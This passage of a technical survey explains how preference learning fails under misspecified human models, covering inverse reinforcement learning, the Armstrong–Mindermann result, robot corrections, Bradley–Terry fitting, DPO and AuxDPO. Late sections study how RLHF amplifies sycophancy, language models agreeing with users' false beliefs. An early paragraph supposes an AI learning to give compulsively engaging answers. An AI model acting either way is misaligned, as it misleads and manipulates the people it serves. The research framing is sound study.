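No measurement can satisfy the third condition. In Zhu's model, the standard of welfare affects neither the choices nor the brain signals, so the data are equally probable whichever standard is correct. Hiding cigarette packets makes the smoker better off if $u^L$ is the standard and worse off if it is $u^S$. Brain data could show that the packets lower $\lambda$, but someone would still have to argue that the long-run interests should count for more.

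Zhu applies the conditions to the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco sales by date of birth. The government's appraisal used no brain measurements. In principle, such measurements could have helped to show whether cues distort young people's decisions to start smoking, and to distinguish this account from the stable-plan account. Existing studies do not do this, because they mostly measure how people react to pictures of cigarettes, not what happens when people decide to buy cigarettes. Brain data also could not have justified the government's use of health as its standard, or shown that date of birth was a fair basis for the restriction.

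Sometimes brain data would add nothing useful even about how people decide. If economists can already measure a bias from behaviour, as they can when calculating some corrective taxes, a brain scan would not change the policy. Zhu's framework is also untested as a way of auditing published studies, and its account of dopamine rests mainly on simple conditioning experiments.

The third condition also applies to the term $B(x,y)$ in Donoso's formula. Zhu points out that a system that maximised striatal activity could steer people towards things that are highly rewarding in the short run but have little long-run benefit. An AI model trained this way might learn to give answers that people find hard to stop reading, whether or not the answers benefit them.

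## Which modelling errors show up in the data

All four responses would be easier to use if a learner could detect when its model was wrong. Sometimes it can, as when the lunch learner has only two reward functions and neither predicts the observed choices well. But a learner that can infer any reward difference settles on −0.20, which predicts the buyer's 45% share of lunch A exactly, so that share doesn't reveal the error.

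No statistical test on those orders can expose the error. A buyer who prefers B by 0.20 will pick A exactly as often as one who prefers A by 1 but feels a pull of 1.2 towards B because it is at the top of the menu. Any sequence of orders is therefore as probable from one buyer as from the other.

### Splitting behaviour into values and mistakes

A learner could try to infer the menu's pull along with the buyer's values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They use the word planner for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An explanation of the observed policy $\pi$ is then any planner $p$ and reward function $R$ for which

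$$p(R)=\pi.$$

For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because we can choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.

Suppose someone buys lunch B every day. They may want B and choose well, want A and always choose the worst option, or care about neither and buy B regardless. Watching them in other shops doesn't help, because each explanation can fit whatever they do there. If the learner doesn't know the person's planner, meaning how they turn rewards into choices, behaviour rules out no reward function. This is much worse than ordinary ambiguity about rewards. Kang shows that if the person follows the entropy-based model, and the learner knows this along with the discount rate and the effects of actions, behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping.

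A machine can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that favouring simple explanations doesn't help the learner here, although it often does against results this general. They measure the complexity of an explanation (a planner and a reward function) by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any such program can be made to produce the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. A few more instructions turn the policy into a useless explanation, such as "this person cares about nothing and behaves like this anyway". In any reasonable programming language, the useless explanation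 is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation of any kind.

Simplicity also fails to separate a reward function from its negative. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so do the negative of that reward function and a planner that reverses its reward function before acting on it. "Maximise comfort" and "minimise discomfort" describe the same behaviour in about the same number of symbols, but a machine that took discomfort as the person's reward would do great harm.

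Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation of human behaviour would be much longer than the useless ones, because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to include that difference. It would also have to settle questions people disagree about, such as which answers to certain gambling problems are rational.

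This shows that a realistic explanation is long, but not that it is longer than necessary. If the brain does produce behaviour by planning towards rewards, the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour might contain something like the true planner and reward function. A preference for simplicity could then rule out the useless explanations. But the reversed explanation would still be about as short as the true one, so the learner could still make the most dangerous error.

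Armstrong and Mindermann argue that penalising explanations that take a long time to run does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does not solve it either, because a learner can use one useless explanation in some situations and a different one in the rest.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People nevertheless recognise each other's mistakes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as rational and which values are plausible. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), which had only limited success in learning biases, relied on such assumptions, including that people are close to Boltzmann-rational.

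In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many such assumptions a machine would need. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let it understand psychology papers and novels, and it would learn the rest from them. In the pessimistic case, the categories are too entangled for this to work, and the machine could read every psychology paper ever written and learn only that people write such papers. For example, Armstrong thinks the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias.

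Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The lunch buyer might order B at noon but say in the evening that A would have been the better choice. If their values are the same at both times, the difference must come from a bias. This comparison could let a learner make fewer assumptions, but it would still need to assume whether to trust what people do or what they approve of when the two conflict.

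An observer could also look at how a person makes a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. She wants to win if she called because her cards gave her good odds, and to lose if she ignored her cards and called because Bob's confidence convinced her that he would win. Her reasoning therefore reveals her goal, but only to an observer who already knows which part of it represents the cards and which represents Bob.

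### Why accurate predictions can hide wrong values

Steinhardt extends the warning about predictive accuracy to any quantity that a model infers but nobody observes. For example, a variable labelled "utility" may not represent the person's utility.

Steinhardt's example is a model of drink purchases that has no data on the weather. People want cold drinks on hot days, but the model may attribute this to another variable that happens to vary with temperature. Its estimates of everyone's tastes may become less certain, or its values for hot and cold drinks may move closer together so that random noise can explain the switching. Each of these changes can improve the model's predictions while distorting its account of what people like.

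Trying new models until one fits the data replaces a wrong model only if that model fits badly. One reader of Steinhardt's essay objects that a capable learner would search this way, just as a competent analyst would replace a straight line with a curve. This works for the line because it visibly misses the points, but in the lunch counter example the search would end immediately because the wrong model already fits.

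Steinhardt and Evans describe three places where IRL is especially exposed:

- **Options.** If a learner believes that someone could have done something they couldn't, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid it.
- **Information.** Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong bottle, or may want the side effects. Someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting it.
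- **Plans.** A website may record a student reading course notes every night but not the exam, or the job that the student gets afterwards. The reading then looks like an end in itself.

Long plans are even harder to recover from brief records of many different people. Similarly, if a survey finds that a candidate's support has risen by 2 percentage points, 2% of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6% may have switched to them and 4% away. A pollster can distinguish these cases by surveying the same people each week, but not by surveying new people each time.

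Some errors of this kind eventually show up in the data. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about and puts it off until the last day. A learner that assumes she plans rationally, apart from random noise, is very confident after six days that the task isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally does the work, its estimate returns almost to where it started, because it can explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. A learner that also allows for excessive impatience never becomes confident that she doesn't care. If the record had stopped on day eight, nothing in it would have corrected the first learner's estimate.

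### Mistakes about the available options

Freedman and colleagues examine in detail errors about the choice set, the options the person had. They distinguish five classes of error by whether the learner adds options the person didn't have, leaves out options they did have, or does both, and by whether the person actually had the best option. The best option is the best among all those the person had or the learner thought they had.

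They tested each class in four 20-by-20 gridworlds. A simulated person had up to 35 moves to get from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner, through squares with varying amounts of lava. The person demonstrated the best route in their choice set. The learner knew the value of the goal but had to infer the values the person assigned to lava and to each extra step.

Freedman and colleagues compared this learner with one given the true choice set. They called the misspecified learner overconfident if its posterior was narrower than the correct one's. Regret was the reward it lost relative to the correct learner, so negative regret means that the mistake helped. Each row averages 24 random cases.

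| Options the learner assumes | Best option open to the person? | Usual effect on confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | Underconfident | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | No clear tendency | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so most mistakes made no difference to what the machine did. The effects on confidence are also only tendencies. For example, the peanut shopper's case belongs in the fourth row if the shopper would have preferred the plain packet. But the observer in that case was overconfident, because a purchase with only one option in view gives no information about preferences.

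The first two rows are mirror images for a reason. Let $G(C,c)$ be the reward that the machine earns after interpreting the choice $c$ as a choice from the set $C$. If the person's real choice set is $C_H$ and the learner assumes $C_R$, the regret is

$$G(C_H,c)-G(C_R,c).$$

Swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the regret, so the average regret is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version. This result need not hold for any particular person. A shopper who always overlooks the plain packet makes the same mistake on every visit, so the errors don't cancel out.

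The last row contains the worst cases, with a regret of up to 24.7. Suppose each step through lava has a reward of −1 for the person, who knows of only two routes, with five and six steps of lava, and takes the five-step route. The learner assumes the person chose among routes with five, two and one steps of lava. It compares two reward functions, one that assigns −1 to each lava step and one that assigns +1. With $\beta=1$, the person's choice has a probability of 1.3% under the first and 94% under the second, so after one demonstration the odds are about 71 to 1 that the person likes lava. The learner gets the sign wrong because the best route the person knew of is the worst in the learner's set.

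If the learner's assumed choice set had also included the six-step route, the odds would have been about 20 to 1, which is less extreme but still badly wrong. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt.

They also tested a more realistic bias in a fifth gridworld. People may take the word "goal" to mean the place where a route has to end, but the learner treats it as only one of several sources of reward. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and demonstrated a long one that crossed lava. The learner inferred that the person had rejected a route that avoided lava. Its posterior was very inaccurate, with a regret of 0.666, but wider than the correct one, with an entropy change of −0.614.

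A learner with a misspecified human model can be both wrong and unsure after a single demonstration. It can still become certain of its wrong answer as demonstrations with the same bias accumulate.

### Choices that the model rules out

The clearest sign of a modelling error is an observation that is impossible under the model. Freedman and colleagues say that if the person chooses something outside the learner's assumed choice set, the learner should fall back on some safe default behaviour.

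This could catch the error about lava. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ would take the six-step route, which the learner believes is unavailable, 27% of the time. In ten trips, the person would have a 96% chance of taking it at least once. But the warning works only for options that the learner has left out. The peanut observer assumed too many options, so no purchase could look impossible.

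### Tests in new situations

Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions across many different situations, including ones that haven't occurred. A model that gets some feature of a person's values wrong will make a wrong prediction in any of those situations where that feature could affect the person's choices. For example, a model that represents someone as enjoying 99 days of boring work will predict that they carry on even when a shortcut to their goal appears.

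Putting A at the top of the lunch counter's menu would test the learner's model. If menu position pulls the buyer equally strongly in both directions, the buyer will now pick A 90% of the time, while the learner still predicts 45%. Ten orders would usually be enough to expose the error, since a buyer who picks A 45% of the time has less than a 1 in 200 chance of picking it nine or more times. Moving the counter to another room would not expose the error, because the menu order would stay the same. The test has to change whatever the model omits, so someone must first suspect what that is.

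*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions an AI system might take in a new situation, given what its past behaviour leaves uncertain about its model of the world. The same idea could help in choosing informative tests for people, because situations in which the remaining explanations of their behaviour predict different actions are good candidates.

Finding the error doesn't settle how to correct it. The two menus imply reward differences of −0.20 and 2.20, and their average is the true value of 1. But this calculation assumes that a lunch's position on the menu isn't part of its value. Someone who valued whatever was listed first would make the same choices, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises again. The assumption is easy to accept in this case.

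Steinhardt and Evans describe a harder case. Bob is a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a huge range of situations, so they conclude that even unlimited data from random hypothetical situations would not lead standard IRL to his true values. They mention the alternative of giving more weight to choices people make after long reflection, expert advice or a trial period, assuming that these choices better reflect their values.

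### Estimating how well each input makes sense

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that infers $\beta$ together with the reward function, to get a graded warning of misspecification. If some reward function the robot considers explains the person's input well, the inferred $\beta$ is high. If none does, the input looks almost random under all of them, so $\beta$ is low and the robot's beliefs about the reward barely change. Scaling up the rewards has the same effect as raising $\beta$, so the robot has to keep the reward weights at a fixed length.

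In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent preferences about efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right reward. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the robot could not represent, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over the possible rewards at the lowest values of $\beta$.

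A different starting position made the second task misleading. Some routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because the other routes were unaffected by the laptop.

A robot that responds to a push while it is moving needs a faster method. For each push $u$, Bobu and colleagues calculate $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about. They then estimate

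$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes straight down, so little effort is wasted and $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone who wants to turn the cup upright may also lower it slightly. If the robot knows only about height, most of that effort looks wasted and $\hat\beta$ is low.

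The robot uses data from earlier participants to convert $\hat\beta$ into the probability that a feature it knows about explains the push. The lower this probability, the less the robot updates, and when it is near zero, the robot almost ignores the push. This method discounts each correction separately, whereas SafeBayes chooses one learning rate for all the data.

Another 12 people tested the method by correcting the robot in four tasks. Estimating $\beta$ gave significantly lower regret than keeping it fixed when the corrections concerned a feature the robot didn't know about, but there was no significant difference when the robot knew about the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning, though they didn't find the robot significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction prevents the robot from learning something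 false but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

Checks of the data are most likely to miss an input whose effect a wrong reward function explains well. At the lunch counter, suppose the reward difference is either 1 or −1 and the learner infers $\beta$. An unbiased buyer's orders lead to the right preference and a $\beta$ of 1. The hurried buyer, who picks B 55% of the time, leads the learner to the wrong preference and a $\beta$ of only 0.20, which might raise suspicion. A more consistent bias would make the orders appear more trustworthy. If the menu's pull were strong enough for the buyer to pick B 90% of the time, $\beta$ would be 2.2.

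Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model can explain an input fairly well, especially if the model is flexible, and recommend collecting more varied data. Their method also doesn't distinguish low confidence caused by a missing feature, which calls for a richer set of rewards, from low confidence caused by a wrong account of how people choose, which calls for a better human model.

### Asking about what the person neglected

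A robot that detects a gap can ask about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that people demonstrating a task rarely attend to everything at once. Someone carrying a mug may carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug gets to another person. An earlier method uses the variation in the demonstrations to find the neglected features, and a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task.

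Before asking anything, the robot keeps what it learned about the features that the person taught well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, choosing the pairs whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the questions focus on them. The robot can also tell the person which features to consider.

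In simulations with one or two neglected features, the revised beliefs improved the average reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard questioning. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a task near a stove. In a study with 12 people, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved the inferred reward, and using both worked better than using either alone.

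Directing attention also has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed how the person felt about that feature but not how to weigh it against the others. One participant similarly reported being unsure how much priority to give the feature in question.

The study with people gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so it tested the robot's questions but not its diagnosis. Merker and colleagues note that errors in the diagnosis carry over into the robot's beliefs. In simulation, when the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and had to ask more questions to recover it. The opposite mistake, classing a neglected feature as well taught, could be harder to notice. Someone who always carries the mug too close to the laptop because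 they have never thought about spills could look like a careful teacher, so the robot would have little reason to ask.

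## What unlimited pairwise comparisons recover

A robot can ask one person about a feature they neglected, but developers of language models usually rely on many raters' votes between pairs of answers. More votes won't necessarily correct the faults of the Bradley–Terry model, because the reward the system learns, even from unlimited votes, depends on which answers the raters compare, how the raters differ, and which rewards the system can represent.

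### From votes to a language model

Write $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the Bradley–Terry curve. Given votes in which a rater preferred answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ for prompt $x$, developers fit a reward model $r$ by minimising

$$-\sum \log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

They then train the language model's policy $\pi$ to maximise the average reward minus $k$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and its starting point $\pi_0$.

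Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation. If the policy can take any form, the best one is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/k)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=k\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

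The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO therefore treats $k\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward and adjusts the language model directly until it fits the votes. With $k=1$, doubling one answer's probability and halving another's implies a reward difference of 1.39 and a predicted 80% chance that a rater prefers the first answer.

### When votes fit Bradley–Terry exactly

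Most analyses assume that the votes came from a Bradley–Terry model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) instead examine when such a model could reproduce the votes. It can do so only if the odds are consistent across pairs, meaning that for any three answers A, B and C, the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C must equal the odds that A beats C.

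Preferences provably fit Bradley–Terry whenever the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come from two independent draws. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between its share of the winners and its share of the losers. If it makes up 30% of the winners and 10% of the losers, its reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Conversely, any set of preferences that fits Bradley–Terry could have come from some pair of independent draws.

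Developers can create such data on purpose by having one system write good answers and another write bad ones. The model will then fit perfectly because of how the developers made the data. The reward measures which system was more likely to have written an answer, which matches what people value only if the developers chose the two systems well. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the fit may fail when somebody makes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, since the two are then no longer independent.

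### How the mix of pairs determines the limit

If the votes don't fit, training converges to the pseudo-true reward as usual. Pukdee and colleagues show how this reward depends on which pairs the raters compare. For a single prompt, let $p(y\succ y')$ be the real share of votes for $y$ over $y'$, and let $w(y,y')$ be the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. The limit is

$$r^\dagger=\arg\min_r\sum_{\text{pairs}} w(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(y\succ y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big).$$

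Each vote on a pair is like a flip of a biased coin, so the expected loss on that pair is the entropy of the flip, which no reward function can change, plus the KL divergence. Averaging these losses, weighted by how often each pair appears, gives the formula. With many prompts, the weights also depend on how often each prompt appears.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. No Bradley–Terry model can produce these win rates, because if B always beats C and A usually beats B, then A would always beat C too. If raters see the three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model puts B first, although most raters prefer A.

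Ten times as many votes in the same proportions would only make the learner more certain of this ranking. Changing how often each pair is compared can reverse it. If more than half of the comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are split evenly among the other pairs, A comes first. The votes don't show which mix of comparisons is right.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the convergence on 16 artificial items for which they knew the true preferences. When the votes fitted a Bradley–Terry model, increasing their number from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted preferences from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. They then altered the preferences so that no Bradley–Terry model fitted, without changing the limit. The learned reward still approached that limit, but the prediction error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points.

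The choice of pairs also matters in real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on the same general-purpose questions. Accuracy ranged from 74% for a dataset focused on safety to 82% for one that resembled the test. One of several reasons for the difference was how well the training pairs covered the distinctions that mattered in the test.

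### When raters want different things

Disagreement between raters is one of the most common reasons that votes don't fit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats it as hidden context, meaning anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's identity is hidden context when developers pool everyone's votes. So are the rater's mood and instructions.

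They prove that if raters see all pairs equally often, and the reward model can assign any reward to any answer, unlimited votes rank the answers by Borda count. This is an old voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\text{average over } y' \text{ of } p(y\succ y').$$

In the example with three answers, A scores 60%, B scores 70% and C scores 20%, which is why B came first. Even though every rater prefers B to C, removing C would make the model rank A above B.

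*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the same theorem without the penalty on large rewards that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the rule favours broadly acceptable answers over answers that some people strongly support. That may be a reasonable way to settle disagreements, but it is a choice about whose preferences count, and developers who fit a reward model may not realise they have made it. Using DPO involves the same choice. It replaces the reward model with an implied reward difference, "not with a theory of whose preferences count", according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

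The loss can be large when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users would gain 1 from reading something else and 20% would gain 10 from reading about the grant. Showing the grant information would leave users better off by 1.2 on average. But 80% of them vote against it, so the fitted reward favours the other content by 1.39. With only two options, the model fits these votes perfectly, just as −0.20 fitted the lunch orders.

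Asking users how much they would gain from each option, instead of which option they prefer, could avoid this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward to the reported gains by least squares gives the average utility. This requires everyone to report their gains honestly and on the same scale, which is also a strong assumption.

Raters can also gain by misrepresenting their preferences when they vote. In the earlier example, the 60% who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. B's score would fall from 70% to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win because its score would stay at 60%.

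Pooled votes also can't show which groups of raters exist. Suppose every pair of answers splits the votes evenly. Half of the raters might rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, which makes B a compromise that nobody ranks last. Or half might rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B, which makes C the compromise. Single comparisons from anonymous raters look the same in both cases. Raheja and Pochhi report a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues, who conclude that raters need to rank at least three answers.

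Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest remedy in which the reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that some hidden context matters. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The estimated ranges revealed the conflict even though the training data didn't label it. Penalising answers with a wide range also made the model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The method shows developers where raters disagree, but developers still have to decide how to resolve it.

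### A fitted reward that reverses a tendency

Inconsistent votes can also give the fitted reward the opposite bias from the one the raters seem to have. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study language models that agree with a user's false belief. They measure the raters' bias as the average log odds that raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user, taken over all such pairs. If the votes fit Bradley–Terry, this equals the average fitted reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. Otherwise, the two numbers can have opposite signs.

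The counterexample has two agreeing answers, $a$ and $b$, and two correcting answers, $c$ and $d$. The language model writes them 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, and these frequencies also determine how often raters compare each pair. Raters prefer $b$ to $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ to $c$ 94% of the time and $c$ to $b$ 64% of the time. No reward function can reproduce this cycle. The average log odds put the agreeing answers ahead by 0.316, but with unlimited votes the fitted rewards put the correcting answers ahead by 0.066.

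This reversal is possible because the votes favour correction by overall win share but agreement by log odds. Agreeing answers win only 48.4% of their comparisons with correcting ones, and the fitted model reproduces that share exactly. The log odds favour agreement because they give great weight to near-certain wins. The 98% win rate for $b$ counts as 3.9, while the 64% win rate for $c$ counts as only 0.6. The fitted reward therefore matches the raters' bias in win share but reverses their bias in log odds. If we swapped the labels of the two groups, the raters' log odds would favour correction and the fitted reward would favour agreement.

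Shapira and colleagues also prove that a strong enough bias persists despite prediction errors. If all real and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, each percentage point of average prediction error can reduce the gap by at most 0.11. In the counterexample, the predictions are wrong by about 17 points on average and one probability is 98%, so the theorem does not guarantee that the bias persists.

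For real language models, a bias that the reward model learns correctly may matter more than one it reverses. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. For roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others. Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to the preferences people express rather than to a failure to model those preferences. If they are right, more votes from the same kinds of raters would preserve it.

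### How DPO can fail with perfect votes

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can go wrong even if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and cast unlimited votes. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any answer. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and answer, so it can express only some reward functions. DPO finds the closest of these to the true reward, again weighting each pair by how often raters compare it.

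Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The starting policy chooses each a third of the time, and training can adjust only one number, $t$. The three probabilities are proportional to

$$e^{t},\quad e^{-t},\quad 1.$$

Raising the first response's probability therefore lowers the second's. Suppose nearly all the votes compare the first response with the third. The first is better by 1, so it wins 73% of the time. With $k=1$, DPO matches that rate by setting $t$ close to 1. This makes the first response the most likely and the second, the best of the three, the least likely. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.85.

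The result depends entirely on the mix of comparisons. In the middle three rows of the table, the other two pairs each get half of the remaining votes.

| Comparisons that raters make | $t$ | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all first against second | −0.50 | 51% | 2.20 |
| One third first against third | −0.43 | 48% | 2.17 |
| 65% first against third | 0.01 | 33% | 2.00 |
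| 90% first against third | 0.60 | 16% | 1.87 |
| Almost all first against third | 1.00 | 9% | 1.85 |

A separate reward model would avoid this problem. With unlimited votes, it would learn the correct differences between the three rewards, as long as raters sometimes compared the second response with the others. Training the same one-number policy on the learned reward would set $t$ to about −1 and raise the average reward to 2.42.

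This error arises because the policy can't represent the true reward, even though the assumptions about the raters are right. More votes of the same kind could not reduce the error, but a larger network could, because it could express more reward functions. A larger network would not help the lunch learner, which could already represent the true reward but was wrong about how the buyer chose.

### AuxDPO

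Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the training data. These numbers help explain the votes, and developers discard them after training. If the numbers could take any values, they might explain all the votes and leave the policy with nothing to learn, so AuxDPO restricts them to changes in reward that, to a first approximation, would not alter the best policy.

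In the example, the restriction means that the first two responses must receive the same extra number. The true rewards then split into a part that the policy can express and a part that it can't:

$$(2,\,3,\,1)=(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+(2.5,\,2.5,\,1).$$

With $k=1$, AuxDPO sets $t$ to −0.5 for any mix that includes all three pairs. The average reward rises to 2.20, still below the 2.42 from a separate reward model. The approximation is accurate only when training keeps the policy close to its starting point. At $k=10$, the two methods almost agree, with $t$ at −0.050 and −0.053.

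Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO on three language models, using two benchmarks and two sources of training data. AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all 12 cases, although another method, IPO, did better than both in one. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on general preference data and then tested on exam-style questions. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO.

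If DPO's errors come from the limits of the network, AuxDPO's advantage should shrink as networks grow. AuxDPO's average percentage improvement over the starting model exceeded DPO's by 14 points for the smallest model, 13 for the next and 10 for the largest. But three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, and the benchmarks measure correct answers, not how much of the gain came from removing this error. AuxDPO also doesn't correct for raters' errors, so if raters reward agreement with false beliefs, a model trained with it should learn to agree with those beliefs.

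### Leaving the choice rule open

Another response to misspecification is to assume less about how rewards produce votes. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps the idea that votes depend on a difference in rewards but drops the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y\succ y')=F\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

Here $F$ can be any function that rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, and the learner doesn't know it in advance.

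Comparisons among three or more answers contain enough structure to learn both the rewards and $F$ from the same votes. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. If $F$ is strictly increasing, the two reward gaps must be equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. Under Bradley–Terry, A would then beat C 84% of the time. If the real figure is 78%, the learner can conclude that $F$ has a different shape and still treat the two gaps as equal. With enough different answers, such comparisons determine the rewards up to their scale and a constant for each prompt. This is enough to find the best policy if developers fix in advance how far it may move from its starting point.

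Kallus develops three methods. The first fits $F$ and the policy together. The second estimates, for each candidate policy, how the share of votes varies with the reward difference the policy implies. The third, without estimating $F$, looks for a policy whose implied reward differences are larger in comparisons the first answer won than in those it lost. Kallus proves that, under suitable conditions, each method converges to the best policy whatever the shape of $F$.

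In a simulation with 1,000 votes per run, Kallus gradually distorted $F$. At the most distorted setting, an answer that was better by 1 won only 56% of the time, but one better by 2 won 94%. All the methods did well when $F$ had the Bradley–Terry shape. As the distortion grew, DPO got worse, while the second method remained the best. A small test with a language model gave similar results, although the third method was the most stable. Both tests used votes that a computer generated from a known reward, so they show that the methods tolerate an unfamiliar $F$, but not that real raters have one.

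The guarantees still require a policy that can express the best solution and training data that cover the answers the starting policy might give. If the policy can't express the best solution, Kallus expects each of the three methods to approach its own closest approximation. These approximations may differ, so the problem Gopalan and colleagues identified can recur.

The most demanding assumption is that a single $F$ applies to every comparison. Raters may differ, but only through random variation unrelated to the answers. The college applicants violate this assumption because their disagreement depends on whether an answer mentions the grant. The lunch buyer does too, because the menu biases the choice towards one particular lunch. In both cases, the option with the higher reward, or the higher average reward, is chosen less than half the time. Since $F$ never decreases, the learner must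 rank the other option higher.

Kallus also discusses an older approach from economics that lets $F$ vary from one comparison to the next, provided that two equally good answers always split the votes evenly. This allows for raters who find some comparisons much harder than others. But the votes then generally show only which answer in each pair is better, not by how much, and even that requires the better answer to win most of the votes.

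## Whether brain data corrects behavioural evidence or repeats its errors

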